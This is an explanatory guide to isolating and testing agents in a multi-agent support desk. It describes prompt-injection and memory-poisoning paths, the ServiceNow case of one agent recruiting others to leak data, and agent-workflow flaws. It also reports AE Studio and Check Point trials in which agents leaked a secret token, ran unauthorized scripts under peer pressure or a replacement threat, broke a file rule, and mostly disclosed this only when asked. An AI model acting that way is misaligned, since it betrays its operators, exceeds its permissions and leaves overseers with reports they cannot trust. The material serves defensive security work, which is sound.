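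Automated review misses many attacks. The best of four prompt injection filters that Dash and colleagues tried detected 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that entries that look harmless alone can be harmful when a search returns them together, so even a careful person can miss the danger. For example, one entry might say that a supervisor's name is enough to approve a refund, and another might name the weekend supervisor. A reviewer should therefore read a new entry alongside the existing ones that the same search would return.

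Expiry dates on memory entries limit the damage from bad entries that review misses. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco recommends managing memory as strictly as passwords, with expiry dates, recorded origins and explicit authorization. Expiry works well for permissions, because an agent that has lost one has to ask again, but if a prohibition such as "don't phone this customer" expires, nothing prevents the call. A separate entry withdrawing a permission could also expire before the permission does, so the withdrawal should update the original entry instead.

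Deletion is the hardest control to complete. If the customer asks the shop to forget her hospital stay, removing one entry may leave the detail in a session summary, a checkpoint, a log and a backup. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents reuse summaries in which contaminated material survives in altered form, so searching for the original words won't find every copy. The shop needs a list of everything that agents derived from the entry. Links such as MemClaw's could help, but they lead from a summary back to its sources, and Margalit and colleagues didn't test tracing in the other direction. With such a list, the shop should delete each affected summary and rebuild it from the remaining sources, since a model asked to edit out the detail might leave a paraphrase. It should also delete old checkpoints, or a resumed session could write the detail back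 into memory. The same list would let the shop quarantine everything that came from a hostile email.

### What the support desk may remember

| Entry | Where it may be stored | Who may write it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers email" | The customer's own record | The shop's code, when she chooses it while logged in | Until she changes it or closes her account |
| "Refund approved" | The refund system, with the order, amount and approver; never agent memory | The refund system, when an authorized manager approves | As an approval, until payment, withdrawal or the end of the day; as an accounting record, as long as the law requires |
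| Access token | Nowhere in memory | No agent | Five minutes, in the payments agent's tool code |

"Prefers email" is safe to keep if the field accepts only "email" or "phone". If the field accepted free text, an impostor could write "prefers email at this new address" and receive replies meant for the customer. The address should stay in her account, where changing it requires a login.

"Refund approved" is riskier, even though it sounds like an ordinary fact. It might have started as a stranger's claim that a manager had approved 200 dollars, which the intake agent repeated and a session summary shortened. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests for this loss of source information by separating what the user said directly, what an assistant stated and what a tool returned. Under its policy, only the user's own words can authorize an action. The shop needs a stricter rule, because its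 customers can ask for refunds but can't approve them. Even a genuine approval is dangerous without its order number, since the payments agent might apply it to the customer's next request. The payments agent should look up the approval in the refund system each time, and stop if there isn't one.

Access tokens should not be stored in memory, because no model needs to read them. The harness can block text that matches the format of the shop's tokens before saving an entry, and a regular scan can look for any that got through. If the scan finds a token that still works, the shop should revoke it before deleting the entry.

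## How far a hostile instruction can travel

An agent may act on a false approval months after it was saved in memory. Within a single case, the same text can reach the payments agent in seconds, through a shared history or because one agent repeats it to another. Containment means limiting the damage to the rest of the system when one agent is wrong or compromised. To plan it, a designer has to work out what an attacker could reach from each agent.

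### Tracing the paths from one email

A reviewer can do this on paper. Mark every agent that reads text from outsiders. Draw an arrow from each agent to every other agent that can read something it writes, whether that is a message, a result, a file or a memory entry. Follow the arrows from the marked agents until no new agent turns up, then list everything the agents on those paths can do:

```
reached  = every agent that reads untrusted text
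repeat     add each agent that can read what a reached agent writes
until      nothing new is added
exposure = every action open to the reached agents, alone or combined
```

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. If one agent can only read a shop's customer records and another can only send email, neither can leak a customer's address alone. But if hostile text reaches both, and the first agent can pass data to the second, an attacker can obtain the address.

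The method assumes that every agent obeys any hostile text it reads. Real attacks sometimes fail, but attackers can try again. Suppose an injected line has a one in five chance of surviving each of three steps. A single email then succeeds less than 1% of the time, but if the attempts are independent, someone who sends 500 emails has a 98% chance of at least one success. Extra steps between the email and the refund therefore slow an attacker down but don't cap the damage.

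At the support desk, the intake agent is the obvious entry point. The records agent may be another, because customers write some of the database's contents, such as delivery notes. A reviewer who marks only the intake agent as an entry point would miss an instruction that someone typed into a delivery note last month.

In the handoff chain, all three agents receive the email word for word. Together, they can look up any customer, refund up to 200 dollars at a time and reply to the sender. An attacker could therefore ask for another customer's address as well as money. The records agent's lookup would add that customer's row to the history, and the payments agent could include the address in its reply.

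If its agents exchange ordinary prose, the coordinator design removes no arrows from the map, because the intake agent's result still reaches the coordinator and the coordinator's briefs reach the other two agents.

### What a restricted result can carry

To cut off the attack and keep the work going, the designer can restrict what an arrow carries. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe the aim as keeping one agent's message a bounded contribution that can't steer the others. At the support desk, the intake agent could return three fields and nothing else:

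```
order:   8812
amount:  45.00
reason:  DAMAGED
```

Ordinary code checks that the order number has four digits, that the amount is between 0.01 and 200.00, and that the reason is one of four codes. If any check fails, the code stops the case. These rules allow about 800 million different results, so each result can carry about as much information as six or seven letters. That is too little to hold an instruction to another agent, however often the attacker tries.

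Small additions can undo the restriction. An order number that can be text of any length can hold a hostile instruction, and so can a comment box attached to a fifth reason code, OTHER. Error messages are easier to overlook. If the code rejects a result and sends the coordinator "invalid reason:" followed by the rejected text, the hostile line still reaches the coordinator. The records agent's results need the same restriction, with a price and two yes-or-no answers instead of a description of the order.

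A false request in the right format still gets through. The sender can claim 200 dollars for a broken item on order 8812, and all three fields pass the check. Comparing the claim with the price in the order's row, or issuing a token limited to that price, reduces the loss to 45 dollars. But checking the format can't show whether the kettle arrived cracked. The sender might also give someone else's order number and learn from the reply what that customer paid. The shop can prevent this by checking that the email came from the address on the order.

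| Design | Agents that hostile text can reach | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff with full history | All three | Refunds of up to 200 dollars each; any customer's record |
| Coordinator, results in prose | All four, if the models repeat the text | The same |
| Coordinator, restricted results, common working folder | All that open the folder | The same, if those agents obey what they find |
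| Coordinator, restricted results, no common storage | Intake agent, and the records agent through customer-written fields | A refund on a false claim of up to 200 dollars, or up to the order's price if code checks it |

The weeks-long dispute doesn't fit into three fields. The shop could have an agent without tools read the whole history and draft a proposal, and a member of staff would then fill in the order number and the amount. This takes staff time, but only in cases where a wrong decision is already more likely.

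### One agent recruits its colleagues

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and internal requests. Its AI agents can call on one another for different tasks. In late 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, added a line to a ticket that told any AI agent reading it to drop its task and email him data from someone else's ticket. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the agent that read the ticket called on others to do this, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email.

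The agent that first read the ticket had an ordinary job, such as sorting tickets into categories. Someone reviewing only its own tools might have found nothing alarming. The danger came from its ability to call other agents, which ServiceNow enables by default. The agents also acted with the permissions of whoever had triggered them, often an administrator, which makes this another case of Hardy's confused deputy, this time involving several agents.

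Costello reported the behaviour to ServiceNow, which by his account answered that the system was working "as designed". The company updated its documentation, emailed customers about the risk and credited him, but left the feature on. ServiceNow had a case. Specialised agents are useful because they collaborate, and the agents in the test used only permissions they already had. But a customer who never chose to connect the ticket reader to the email sender has little reason to look for a path between them. Costello asked that companies have to switch the feature on themselves, which would at least require someone to decide whether the agents should be connected.

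Costello also argued that only a person in the loop could fix the problem. That seems too strong for an agent that sorts tickets, since it can do its job without being able to call other agents. A job that needs both customer records and email is harder to secure, and requiring a person's approval or restricting the result would be worth the inconvenience in that case. AppOmni sells tools for finding risky settings in such platforms, so it has an interest in the outcome, but ServiceNow's warning to customers supports the basic finding.

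A hostile instruction can do harm without leaking data. Jing and colleagues describe CORBA, an attack in which a malicious pattern spreads from agent to agent and blocks useful coordination. A reviewer assessing the possible damage at the support desk should therefore include the chance that one email stops the desk from answering anyone.

### Files that the next stage trusts

Text can pass between agents through a shared workspace, even if they never call each other. Many software teams run programming agents in stages, such as one that reads a bug report, one that runs commands and one that publishes the outcome. In July 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security reported tests of such workflows at three AI companies. With Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, he found that when stages shared a workspace, the next stage treated what an earlier one had written there as trusted context. OpenAI's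 sandbox protected a list of paths, but the list was based on assumptions about which files needed protection.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* gives Meged's account but includes no reply from OpenAI. The mechanism he describes is easy to reproduce in the support desk example. If the intake agent can write to the working folder and the payments agent loads instructions or notes from it, the restricted result no longer protects the payments agent, because an attacker can reach it by getting the intake agent to save a file there.

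The same tests exposed a different weakness in Anthropic's workflow. One check approved a command because the command only read data, and a separate default published the output. Although each decision was reasonable by itself, the combination could publish a secret. Google's Gemini CLI ran the command without enforcing a restriction that the operator had configured. Google's advisory carried the maximum severity score of 10.

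Meged recommends checking trust again where a later stage uses the data, since approval to read a file may not cover publishing it. He also recommends that teams trace every path by which an agent's output, or any state it can influence, reaches a stage with different privileges. This means including files and settings in the reachability map as well as agents. At the support desk, the quickest fix would be to remove the intake agent's write access to the folder, because it produces three fields and no files.

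### Designs that separate reading from acting

Restricted results are one version of an older idea, which is that a model reading untrusted text shouldn't decide what to do. Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as VAR1, and the privileged model can write "show VAR1 to the user" without seeing its contents. Willison expected this design to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

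The pattern protects the choice of action but not the values used in it. If VAR1 is supposed to hold a reply address, an attacker can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model will use it without checking it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, was built to close this gap. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anything untrusted has been read. A special interpreter then runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it. For a refund, the program might be:

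```
email  = read_message(317)
order  = extract(email, "order number")
row    = look_up(order)
refund(order, row.price)
```

The third line could fetch any order in the database, but the email can't add a fifth line to the program. Before issuing the refund, the interpreter checks where each value came from against the shop's policy. A policy might require the amount to come from the database, and then the email's line about 200 dollars would have no effect. The order number does come from the email, so the policy must also specify which orders this sender may name.

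On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended agent solved 84%. Both figures come from 2025 models and are out of date. Newer models don't remove the structural cause of the loss, which is that a program fixed in advance can't adapt to what the agent discovers, and no safe program exists for a request such as "do whatever the email asks".

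CaMeL assumes a trusted user whose words can determine the plan, but at the support desk the request comes from a customer, who is a stranger. The trusted party is the shop, and its refund procedure hardly changes from one email to the next. The shop could therefore write the four lines once, have a programmer review them, and use models only to extract the order number and word the reply.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), keeps more of the usual agent loop because the model still chooses its next step as it goes. The surrounding program labels each piece of data by whether it is trustworthy and who may read it, and puts untrusted tool results in variables outside the model's context. To learn something about a hidden result, the planning model can have a quarantined model answer in a narrow format,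 such as yes or no. It can also open the variable, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the program refuses any later action that requires a trusted context.

For the kettle, the planner could ask whether the email reports a damaged item and get back "yes" without reading any of the customer's text. For the dispute, it would probably have to open the messages, and it would then lose the ability to pay. This is awkward but sensible, because a person should confirm a decision based on weeks of a stranger's messages. Like SEAgent's rules, these protections depend on correct labels. If someone marks the delivery-note field as trusted, FIDES will let its contents influence what the agent does.

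IsolateGPT separates tools rather than steps. Each tool has its own isolated model, and requests between these models pass through a central hub in a defined format. Wu, Roesner and colleagues, who built the system, reported in 2025 that it added less than 30% to the running time for three quarters of their test queries. Attacks by Ji and colleagues showed that the hub remains the weak point. CaMeL and FIDES address this weakness by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model.

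### Attackers who adapt

A defence can score well because the test attacks were written before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. The defences mainly trained or instructed a model to resist attacks, or used another model to detect them.

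Results from 2026 extend the lesson to the software around the model. Meged reported a series of flaws in Anthropic's default workflow for Claude Code. Anthropic fixed each one and paid him for reporting it, and he used each fix to work out where to look next. In the final round he could still recover secrets, through a channel that the earlier fixes hadn't closed and that was harder to detect. He gives no success rates. He doesn't call the fixes careless, but he objects that each closed one hole and left the trust arrangement between stages unchanged.

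Ji and colleagues also adapted their attacks to the opening each design left, which was the hub in IsolateGPT and a single value in CaMeL's fixed plan. Neither attack used thousands of automated attempts, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

This evidence favours limits that hold however the model responds to an email. An attacker who sends ten thousand emails to a desk with restricted results can still pass on only an order number, an amount and a code with each one. Repeated attempts do help with false claims, because the attacker can keep guessing order numbers until one matches. The shop would therefore need to limit how many failed lookups one sender can cause.

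### When the other agents apply the pressure

These designs rely on agents communicating only through the channels the designer provided. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned common channel. A map of the intended design wouldn't show such a channel, so the reviewer also has to check what each agent is technically able to write and who else could read it.

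Once agents can read each other, they may influence one another with no hidden instruction at all. The software company AE Studio tested this in autumn 2026 in trials inspired by the July incident. It gave programming agents a broken pricing service to repair and a secret token they were told not to share. The agents could also visit a forum populated by 24 other agents, which had the solution but demanded the token and the running of a setup script before they would help. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* and HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* report these results:

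| Situation | Posted the token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Forum with 24 agents, 181 runs | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |
| Task that didn't mention the forum, 49 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs |

In the last group, 80% of the agents found and opened the forum without being told about it, and 59% signed up. So leaving a channel out of the brief is poor protection if the agent can reach it. AE Studio also told some agents that this was their last attempt before another agent replaced them. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents that faced no such threat.

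GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have no complete score because their providers' content filters cut the trials short. The trials came from an internal hackathon. Neither account specifies whether the token was also demanded in the ordinary forum. If it wasn't, the gap between the forums reflects the demand as much as the number of agents making it.

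If a payments agent's refund kept failing and another agent offered to help in exchange for its key, the payments agent would be in a similar position to these programming agents. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, advises treating anything a model can access as something outsiders can access. If a broker held the key, the agent would have no key to hand over. The agent would still have to be prevented from running scripts, which it doesn't need to do to issue a refund.

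Agents can also be swayed by example. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes an experiment at the security company Check Point in which an agent had to write a financial report but was forbidden to open the folder that held a file it needed. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers. When teammates argued for breaking the rule, violations fell from 33% of runs to between 9% and 17%. Seeing teammates change their own minds about the rule raised violations, from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight.

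The researchers had tuned the task so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which makes any influence easiest to detect. The rates therefore don't predict how a typical agent behaves, and the tests covered a single model. But the results point to a problem for any shared record, because an injection filter looks for instructions, and an update in which another agent reports changing its mind contains none. At a support desk with a shared history, a payments agent that reads how an earlier agent waived the 30-day limit might waive it too.

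Asking the agents afterwards helps only in part. In the AE Studio trials, 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token mentioned it unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 mentioned it unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. (The totals of 43 and 117 are larger than 15% and 24% of 181, so they must include other runs.) But Check Point's agent never named a teammate as a reason in more than 400 violations. A harness could ask every agent at the end of each case whether it shared a credential or ran outside code, but the agents' explanations of why they did so shouldn't be relied on.

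### What no single reviewer can see

Separation can hide attacks from the people and programs that look for them. Suppose an email from an unfamiliar address requests a 45-dollar refund on order 8812, which belongs to someone else. The intake agent sees the sender's address and a polite complaint. The records agent sees a real order that nobody has refunded, and the payments agent sees a small amount with a valid reason. Each step looks normal, but an agent with the full history could notice that the sender's address doesn't match the one on the order.

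Jing and colleagues point out that a sequence of tool calls can be unsafe even when each call looks harmless. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, apply this point to the screens on which people approve an agent's actions. In one of their examples, a request to "schedule follow-up emails" conceals five tool calls, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. When a chain of calls crosses from one agent to another, each agent's screen shows only that agent's calls, so nobody sees the whole chain. Nguyen and colleagues compiled their list of threats with the help of generative AI and had an expert check it, so it identifies risks but does not measure how often they occur.

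Reviewing agents that see different material can catch some of what the others miss. Cursor, which makes programming software, gave one reviewer the full transcript of another agent's work, a second only the finished output, and a third only the codebase. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that none caught everything, but their combined judgement was more reliable. However, Cursor was looking for faults in code, and an attack planned to get past all three reviewers is harder to catch than an honest mistake.

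The shop can catch the mismatched address with ordinary code, without adding another agent. The code can take the sender's address from the mail system, compare it with the one in the order's row, and hold the refund if they differ. It can also count refunds per customer and per day, which an agent that starts fresh with each case can't do. These checks need a common case number in every agent's log so that the shop can reconstruct the steps in order.

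Detecting patterns that nobody anticipated requires a reviewer that reads the combined log. This reviewer would see everything left out of the other agents' briefs, including the hospital stay, so it adds a recipient to the shop's privacy policy. It would also read the hostile email. The shop can limit the risk by giving the reviewer no tools and letting it return only "continue" or "hold". At worst, an email that deceives the reviewer could then let through a refund that had passed every other check, or delay an honest customer until staff review the case.

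## Testing that the separation holds

The designs above protect the shop only if the running system behaves as intended. The shop can check this on a copy of the support desk, with invented customers and a refund service that moves no money.

### Statements that can fail

"The agents are isolated" can't fail a test, because it doesn't specify what would count as a failure. The table of what crosses at the support desk lists each item and who can read it, so the shop can turn its rows into statements about particular agents and data. These are for a coordinator with restricted results, no common folder and single-use refund tokens:

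| Statement | The statement fails if |
|---|---|
| The payments agent never receives email text | Any of its requests to the model contains words or facts found only in the email |
| The payments agent never receives an address | Any of its requests contains one |
| The intake agent can't read the customer database | A query under its identity returns a row |
| The coordinator receives only an order number, an amount and a reason code from the intake agent | Any other text gets through |
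| A cancelled refund token pays nothing | The refund service accepts it |
| A new case starts without earlier customers' data | The first request contains any |
| Staff can trace every refund to a message | A link in the chain is missing |

In a handoff chain with full history, the first statement is false by design, so the shop would test a narrower statement, such as "the filter removes the database row".

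### Planting markers

A marker is an invented value that appears nowhere else, so finding it shows where a piece of text came from. The shop plants a different one in each agent's data:

| Where | Marker | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | "Quillmere Infirmary", as the hospital | Intake agent |
| Customer database | "14 Vantrell Lane", as the address | Records agent |
| Refund token | A token that works only in the test system | Payments agent's tool code |
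| Memory | An earlier customer's town, "Osmereth" | Agents working on that customer's cases |

Each invented customer needs a separate set of markers, so that a match can also reveal a mix-up between customers. The markers should look like ordinary data, because a value such as TEST-MARKER-01 could show an agent that it is being tested. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A random code would also understate leakage, because models pass on facts about people's lives more readily than identifiers.

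After running the cases, the shop searches each agent's requests to the model, then all briefs, results, tool arguments, files, memory entries and logs. Software can change text as it passes it along, so "Vantrell Lane" may appear as "Vantrell%20Lane" in a web address. The search should therefore decode the text first, ignore capitalization and look for "Vantrell" alone.

The search also has to find each marker where it belongs. If "Quillmere" is missing from the intake agent's own requests, the recording is incomplete, and not finding it elsewhere proves little. If a service encrypts the messages between agents, as OpenAI's multi-agent feature does, the shop should record the statement as untested for those messages.

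### Catching paraphrases

A search for "Quillmere" would miss a brief that reads "late claim accepted on medical grounds". To catch this, a second model can read each message and answer a narrow question, such as whether the text states or implies that the customer was ill. The shop should first test this detector on messages for which it already knows the answer. Even a good detector raises false alarms that people have to check. The one used for AgentLeak wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages, and at that rate 300 clean cases with ten messages each would produce about 144.

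In a paired test, which doesn't depend on recognising particular phrases, the shop runs the same case twice and changes only the customer's reason for writing late, from a hospital stay to a holiday. If a brief can contain only an order number and an amount, the two briefs should match exactly. If the amounts repeatedly differ, the hospital stay is influencing the decision even though no brief mentions it.

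Prose briefs vary from run to run anyway, so for those the shop can give both versions to a model in random order and have it guess which customer was in hospital. If nothing about the reason gets through, the guesses will be right about half the time. Across 40 different cases, 28 or more correct guesses would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A score near 20 is weaker evidence of separation than a high score is of a leak, because the model may have missed a clue.

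### Permissions without the model

To test an agent's permissions, the shop runs a short script in the agent's container, under the agent's identity, that tries to access every resource directly. The script doesn't call the model, so the prompt can't affect the result. If the agent declines to open the customer database, that shows how the model responded to one prompt, not whether the permissions would have blocked access.

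| Identity | Mailbox | Customer database | Refund service | Log files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Send replies only | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Intake agent | Read only | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Records agent | Refuse | Read only | Refuse | Refuse |
| Payments agent | Refuse | Refuse | Pay, with a valid token | Refuse |

The script should also try the permitted actions, because a test that checks only for refusals would pass if the refund service were switched off. The script should try to write data using the records agent's read-only login. AWS lets customers limit an agent's actions to certain regions, hours or networks, and a test of such a limit has to include a request from outside it.

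Some systems check permissions only when they start. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an agent that sorts support tickets uses a scheduling component from another company. An attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on permission decisions made at start-up, and the attacker moves on to agents that handle billing and refunds. To test for this, the shop can withdraw the records agent's database permission during a run and check that the agent's next query fails.

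The shop should also test who can assign work to the payments agent. The script uses the intake agent's identity to send it a brief labelled as coming from the coordinator, then resends a genuine brief from an hour earlier. The harness should reject both.

### Bad results, cancelled tokens and new sessions

The shop tests the format check with results that should fail, such as an order number followed by a sentence, an amount of 200.01, the reason OTHER, a missing field, and an extra field called "note". The code should reject each one, and no part of the rejected text should appear in the coordinator's next request.

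Longer results need a different check. *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, recommends attaching a receipt that software can check, with fields for status, evidence, commands run and open questions. The receiver can then reject a result that lacks evidence before starting more work. The shop can test this by deleting the evidence field. However, the called agent writes the receipt, so even a complete one doesn't prove that the commands ran. The shop can confirm that by checking the harness's log.

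To test cancellation, the shop issues two refund tokens. It uses the first to confirm that tokens work, then cancels the second and tries to use it. If the service accepts a cancelled token for a while, the shop should measure the delay with more tokens. It should also try a token just after its five-minute limit, and an old key after replacing it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, lists regular replacement of agents' credentials as a requirement in its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS).

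To test new sessions, the shop completes a case for one invented customer, opens a case for another, and searches the second case's requests for the first customer's markers. It then repeats the test after a restart, with a resumed session, and with both cases running at once. The simultaneous run matters because two cases may share an object in the program's memory that a sequential test would clear between them.

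### How many runs are enough

The permission tests need few repetitions, since ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request. What a model writes in a brief varies, so a clean run may be luck. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
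```

| Independent runs without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true leak rate were 1%, 300 runs would all be free of leaks less than 5% of the time. A shop that handles 200 refunds a day could still have two leaks a day at that rate. The 1% bound also assumes that the detector finds every leak. If it misses half of them, the bound for 300 clean runs doubles to about 2%.

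These figures apply only to the kind of case in the sample. Running the kettle email 300 times shows how often that email leads to a leak, but not how often the long dispute would, because the dispute contains different facts and may lead the model to explain more. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also say that current tests of agents may depend on the scenario and on small changes in wording.

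Suppose the shop runs ten scenarios 30 times each and sees no leaks. If each scenario either always leaks or never does, the 300 runs contain only ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the leak rate is 26%. The true bound may be lower, but the shop can't tell from a clean result how similar the runs of one scenario are. The shop would do better to run 300 different cases once each, drawn at random from its past cases, with invented details replacing the real ones. At the 17 cents per long dispute calculated earlier, this would cost about $51, plus the cost of the paraphrase detector.

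None of these bounds apply to attackers, who can keep looking for an email that works. Against hostile emails, the shop should rely on the reachability map and the permission tests.

### A log that connects a refund to a request

When a test fails, the shop has to find out where the data came from. Jing and colleagues describe recent research that tries to identify which agent, message and step caused a failure in a multi-agent system. This is much easier if the harness records the connections as it runs. An entry for the kettle refund might look like this:

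```
case:         2291
step:         14, started by step 11
request from: sender of message 317
authority:    support manager
called by:    coordinator
acting:       payments agent
brief:        B-0093
action:       refund 45 dollars on order 8812
credential:   token 7c1e (its identifier, not the token)
decision:     allowed under refund rule 3
versions:     model, framework, prompt, tools
```

From this entry, staff can open the brief, then trace back through the coordinator's step 11 to the result that supplied the order number and the message it came from. The request and the authority need separate lines because the customer asked for the refund, but it was paid on the manager's authority. To test the log, someone who didn't build the system can pick ten refunds at random and trace each to its email.

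A complete log could easily become the store of private data that the briefs were meant to prevent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend recording prompts, tool calls, memory use and internal reasoning. An earlier draft of the AISVS logging chapter, translated into Japanese as *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, excludes prompt and response text from logs by default and masks credentials before logging.

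The shop can reconcile the two with separate stores. The main log holds entries like the one above for every case. A second store holds the text of briefs and results, deletes it after, say, 30 days, and records which staff member opened it and why. The harness removes credentials before writing to either store. If the shop also builds the log reviewer described earlier, it is the only agent that needs read access.

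The AISVS draft includes a hash of the input in each log entry. Staff can use the hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text, to confirm later which text an agent received. But anyone who reads the log could recover a short input, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matches. HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use, prevents this if the shop keeps the key outside the log.

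The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs. The permission script covers write access, and searching both stores for the markers will show whether the masking works.

### When to test again

A passing result applies to the versions that the shop tested. The permission, format, token and session tests take minutes, so they can run automatically after every change. The larger sample is worth repeating after these:

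| Change | What it could alter | Tests that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including an update under the same name | What agents put in briefs and results | Markers and paraphrases, full sample |
| Framework version | Defaults, filters, saved state | All of them |
| Default history setting | What the next agent receives | Markers, new sessions |
| New tool, or new code in an old one | Which data and actions an agent can reach | Permissions, markers in the tool's inputs and outputs |
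| System prompt | How much agents explain to each other | Markers and paraphrases |
| Memory or session storage | What returns in later cases | New sessions, markers |

The shop should run a full test after a framework upgrade because the upgrade can change a default without any edit to the shop's own code, as happened with nested history in two successive versions of OpenAI's SDK. A new tool adds arrows to the reachability map, so the shop should redraw it before deciding which cases to add.

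### Matching the tests to official guidance

Three entries in OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) bear directly on separation. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, ASI03 covers agents that misuse or leak inherited credentials and access, ASI06 covers poisoned memory and context, and ASI07 covers unprotected messages between agents. A team that tested only for these three risks could miss a coordinator that puts too much information in a legitimate brief.

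The Top 10 lists risks, while AISVS contains 191 requirements that a reviewer can check. OWASP sorts these requirements into three levels and recommends at least the second for systems that serve customers or process personal data, such as the support desk. Reviewers should cite the version with each requirement because the numbering changes. Logging, for example, moved from chapter 13 in the draft to chapter 12 in version 1.0. Version 0.8 of OWASP's scoring system for agent risks also lists "Agent Untraceability" as a core risk.

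CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance on 1 May with its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts and the US National Security Agency.

| Test | OWASP | Joint government guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Markers and paraphrases | ASI03 for credentials, ASI06 for memory | Monitor internal operations as well as inputs and outputs |
| Permissions | ASI03; AISVS chapter 5 | Minimum privileges, with a check on every request |
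| Forged and repeated briefs | ASI07 | Authenticate calls between agents; check that messages are intact and recent |
| Badly formatted results | AISVS chapter 2 | Strict boundaries at handoffs |
| Cancelled and expired tokens | ASI03; AISVS v1.0-C9.4.3 | Credentials that expire when the job ends |
| New sessions | ASI06; AISVS chapter 8 | Isolation and segmentation |
| Tracing | AISVS chapter 12 | One audit log for all exchanges between agents |
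| Testing again | AISVS chapter 3 | Evaluate under changes in models, tools and access |

The agencies set no sample sizes or acceptable leak rates, so the shop has to choose its own. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A desk that reads customer records and pays refunds arguably falls outside that advice, even if it passes every test here. They say that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Immature evaluation methods are a bigger problem for tests of what a model writes than for permission tests, which use established techniques.

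More specific US guidance is still to come. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists multi-agent systems as a proposed use case, but as of 20 October 2026 the only outline available was for predictive AI.

### One failed test, from symptom to repair

Suppose the shop runs 300 different cases and finds customers' marker addresses in three refund notes, which the payments agent writes as free text. Then the claim that the payments agent never receives an address is false.

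The log links each note to its brief, which contains only an order number and an amount. The shop then searches the payments agent's requests and finds addresses in 12 cases, including nine where the address never reached a note. In all 12, the address first appears in the output of the tool that checks for earlier refunds. These are also the only cases in the sample where the customer had already received a partial refund. The leak rate is therefore 4% overall but 100% for customers with an earlier partial refund, and running the kettle email 300 times would not have revealed the leak.

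The records agent's lookup tool saves the whole database row in the local context object, which the harness passes to every tool. When the payments agent's refund check finds an earlier refund, it returns the entire object instead of "yes". The permission tests passed because the payments agent's identity couldn't query the database, but its refund check already had the row from the context object.

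The shop changes the lookup tool to save only the three facts the coordinator needs, and the refund check to return only "yes" or "no". Either change would stop this leak, and having both protects the shop if someone later undoes one. Telling the payments agent to leave addresses out of its notes would fix the notes but leave the addresses in its context. The shop also replaces the free-text note with a short list of codes.

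An ordinary software test then confirms that the refund check returns one word when an earlier refund exists. The shop repeats the full sample and adds 60 new cases with partial refunds, because 12 clean cases would leave an upper bound of 22% on the leak rate for that group. Sixty clean cases would lower it to about 5%. If the live desk has been running the same code, the shop must also search that desk's refund notes for addresses, starting with customers who had an earlier partial refund.
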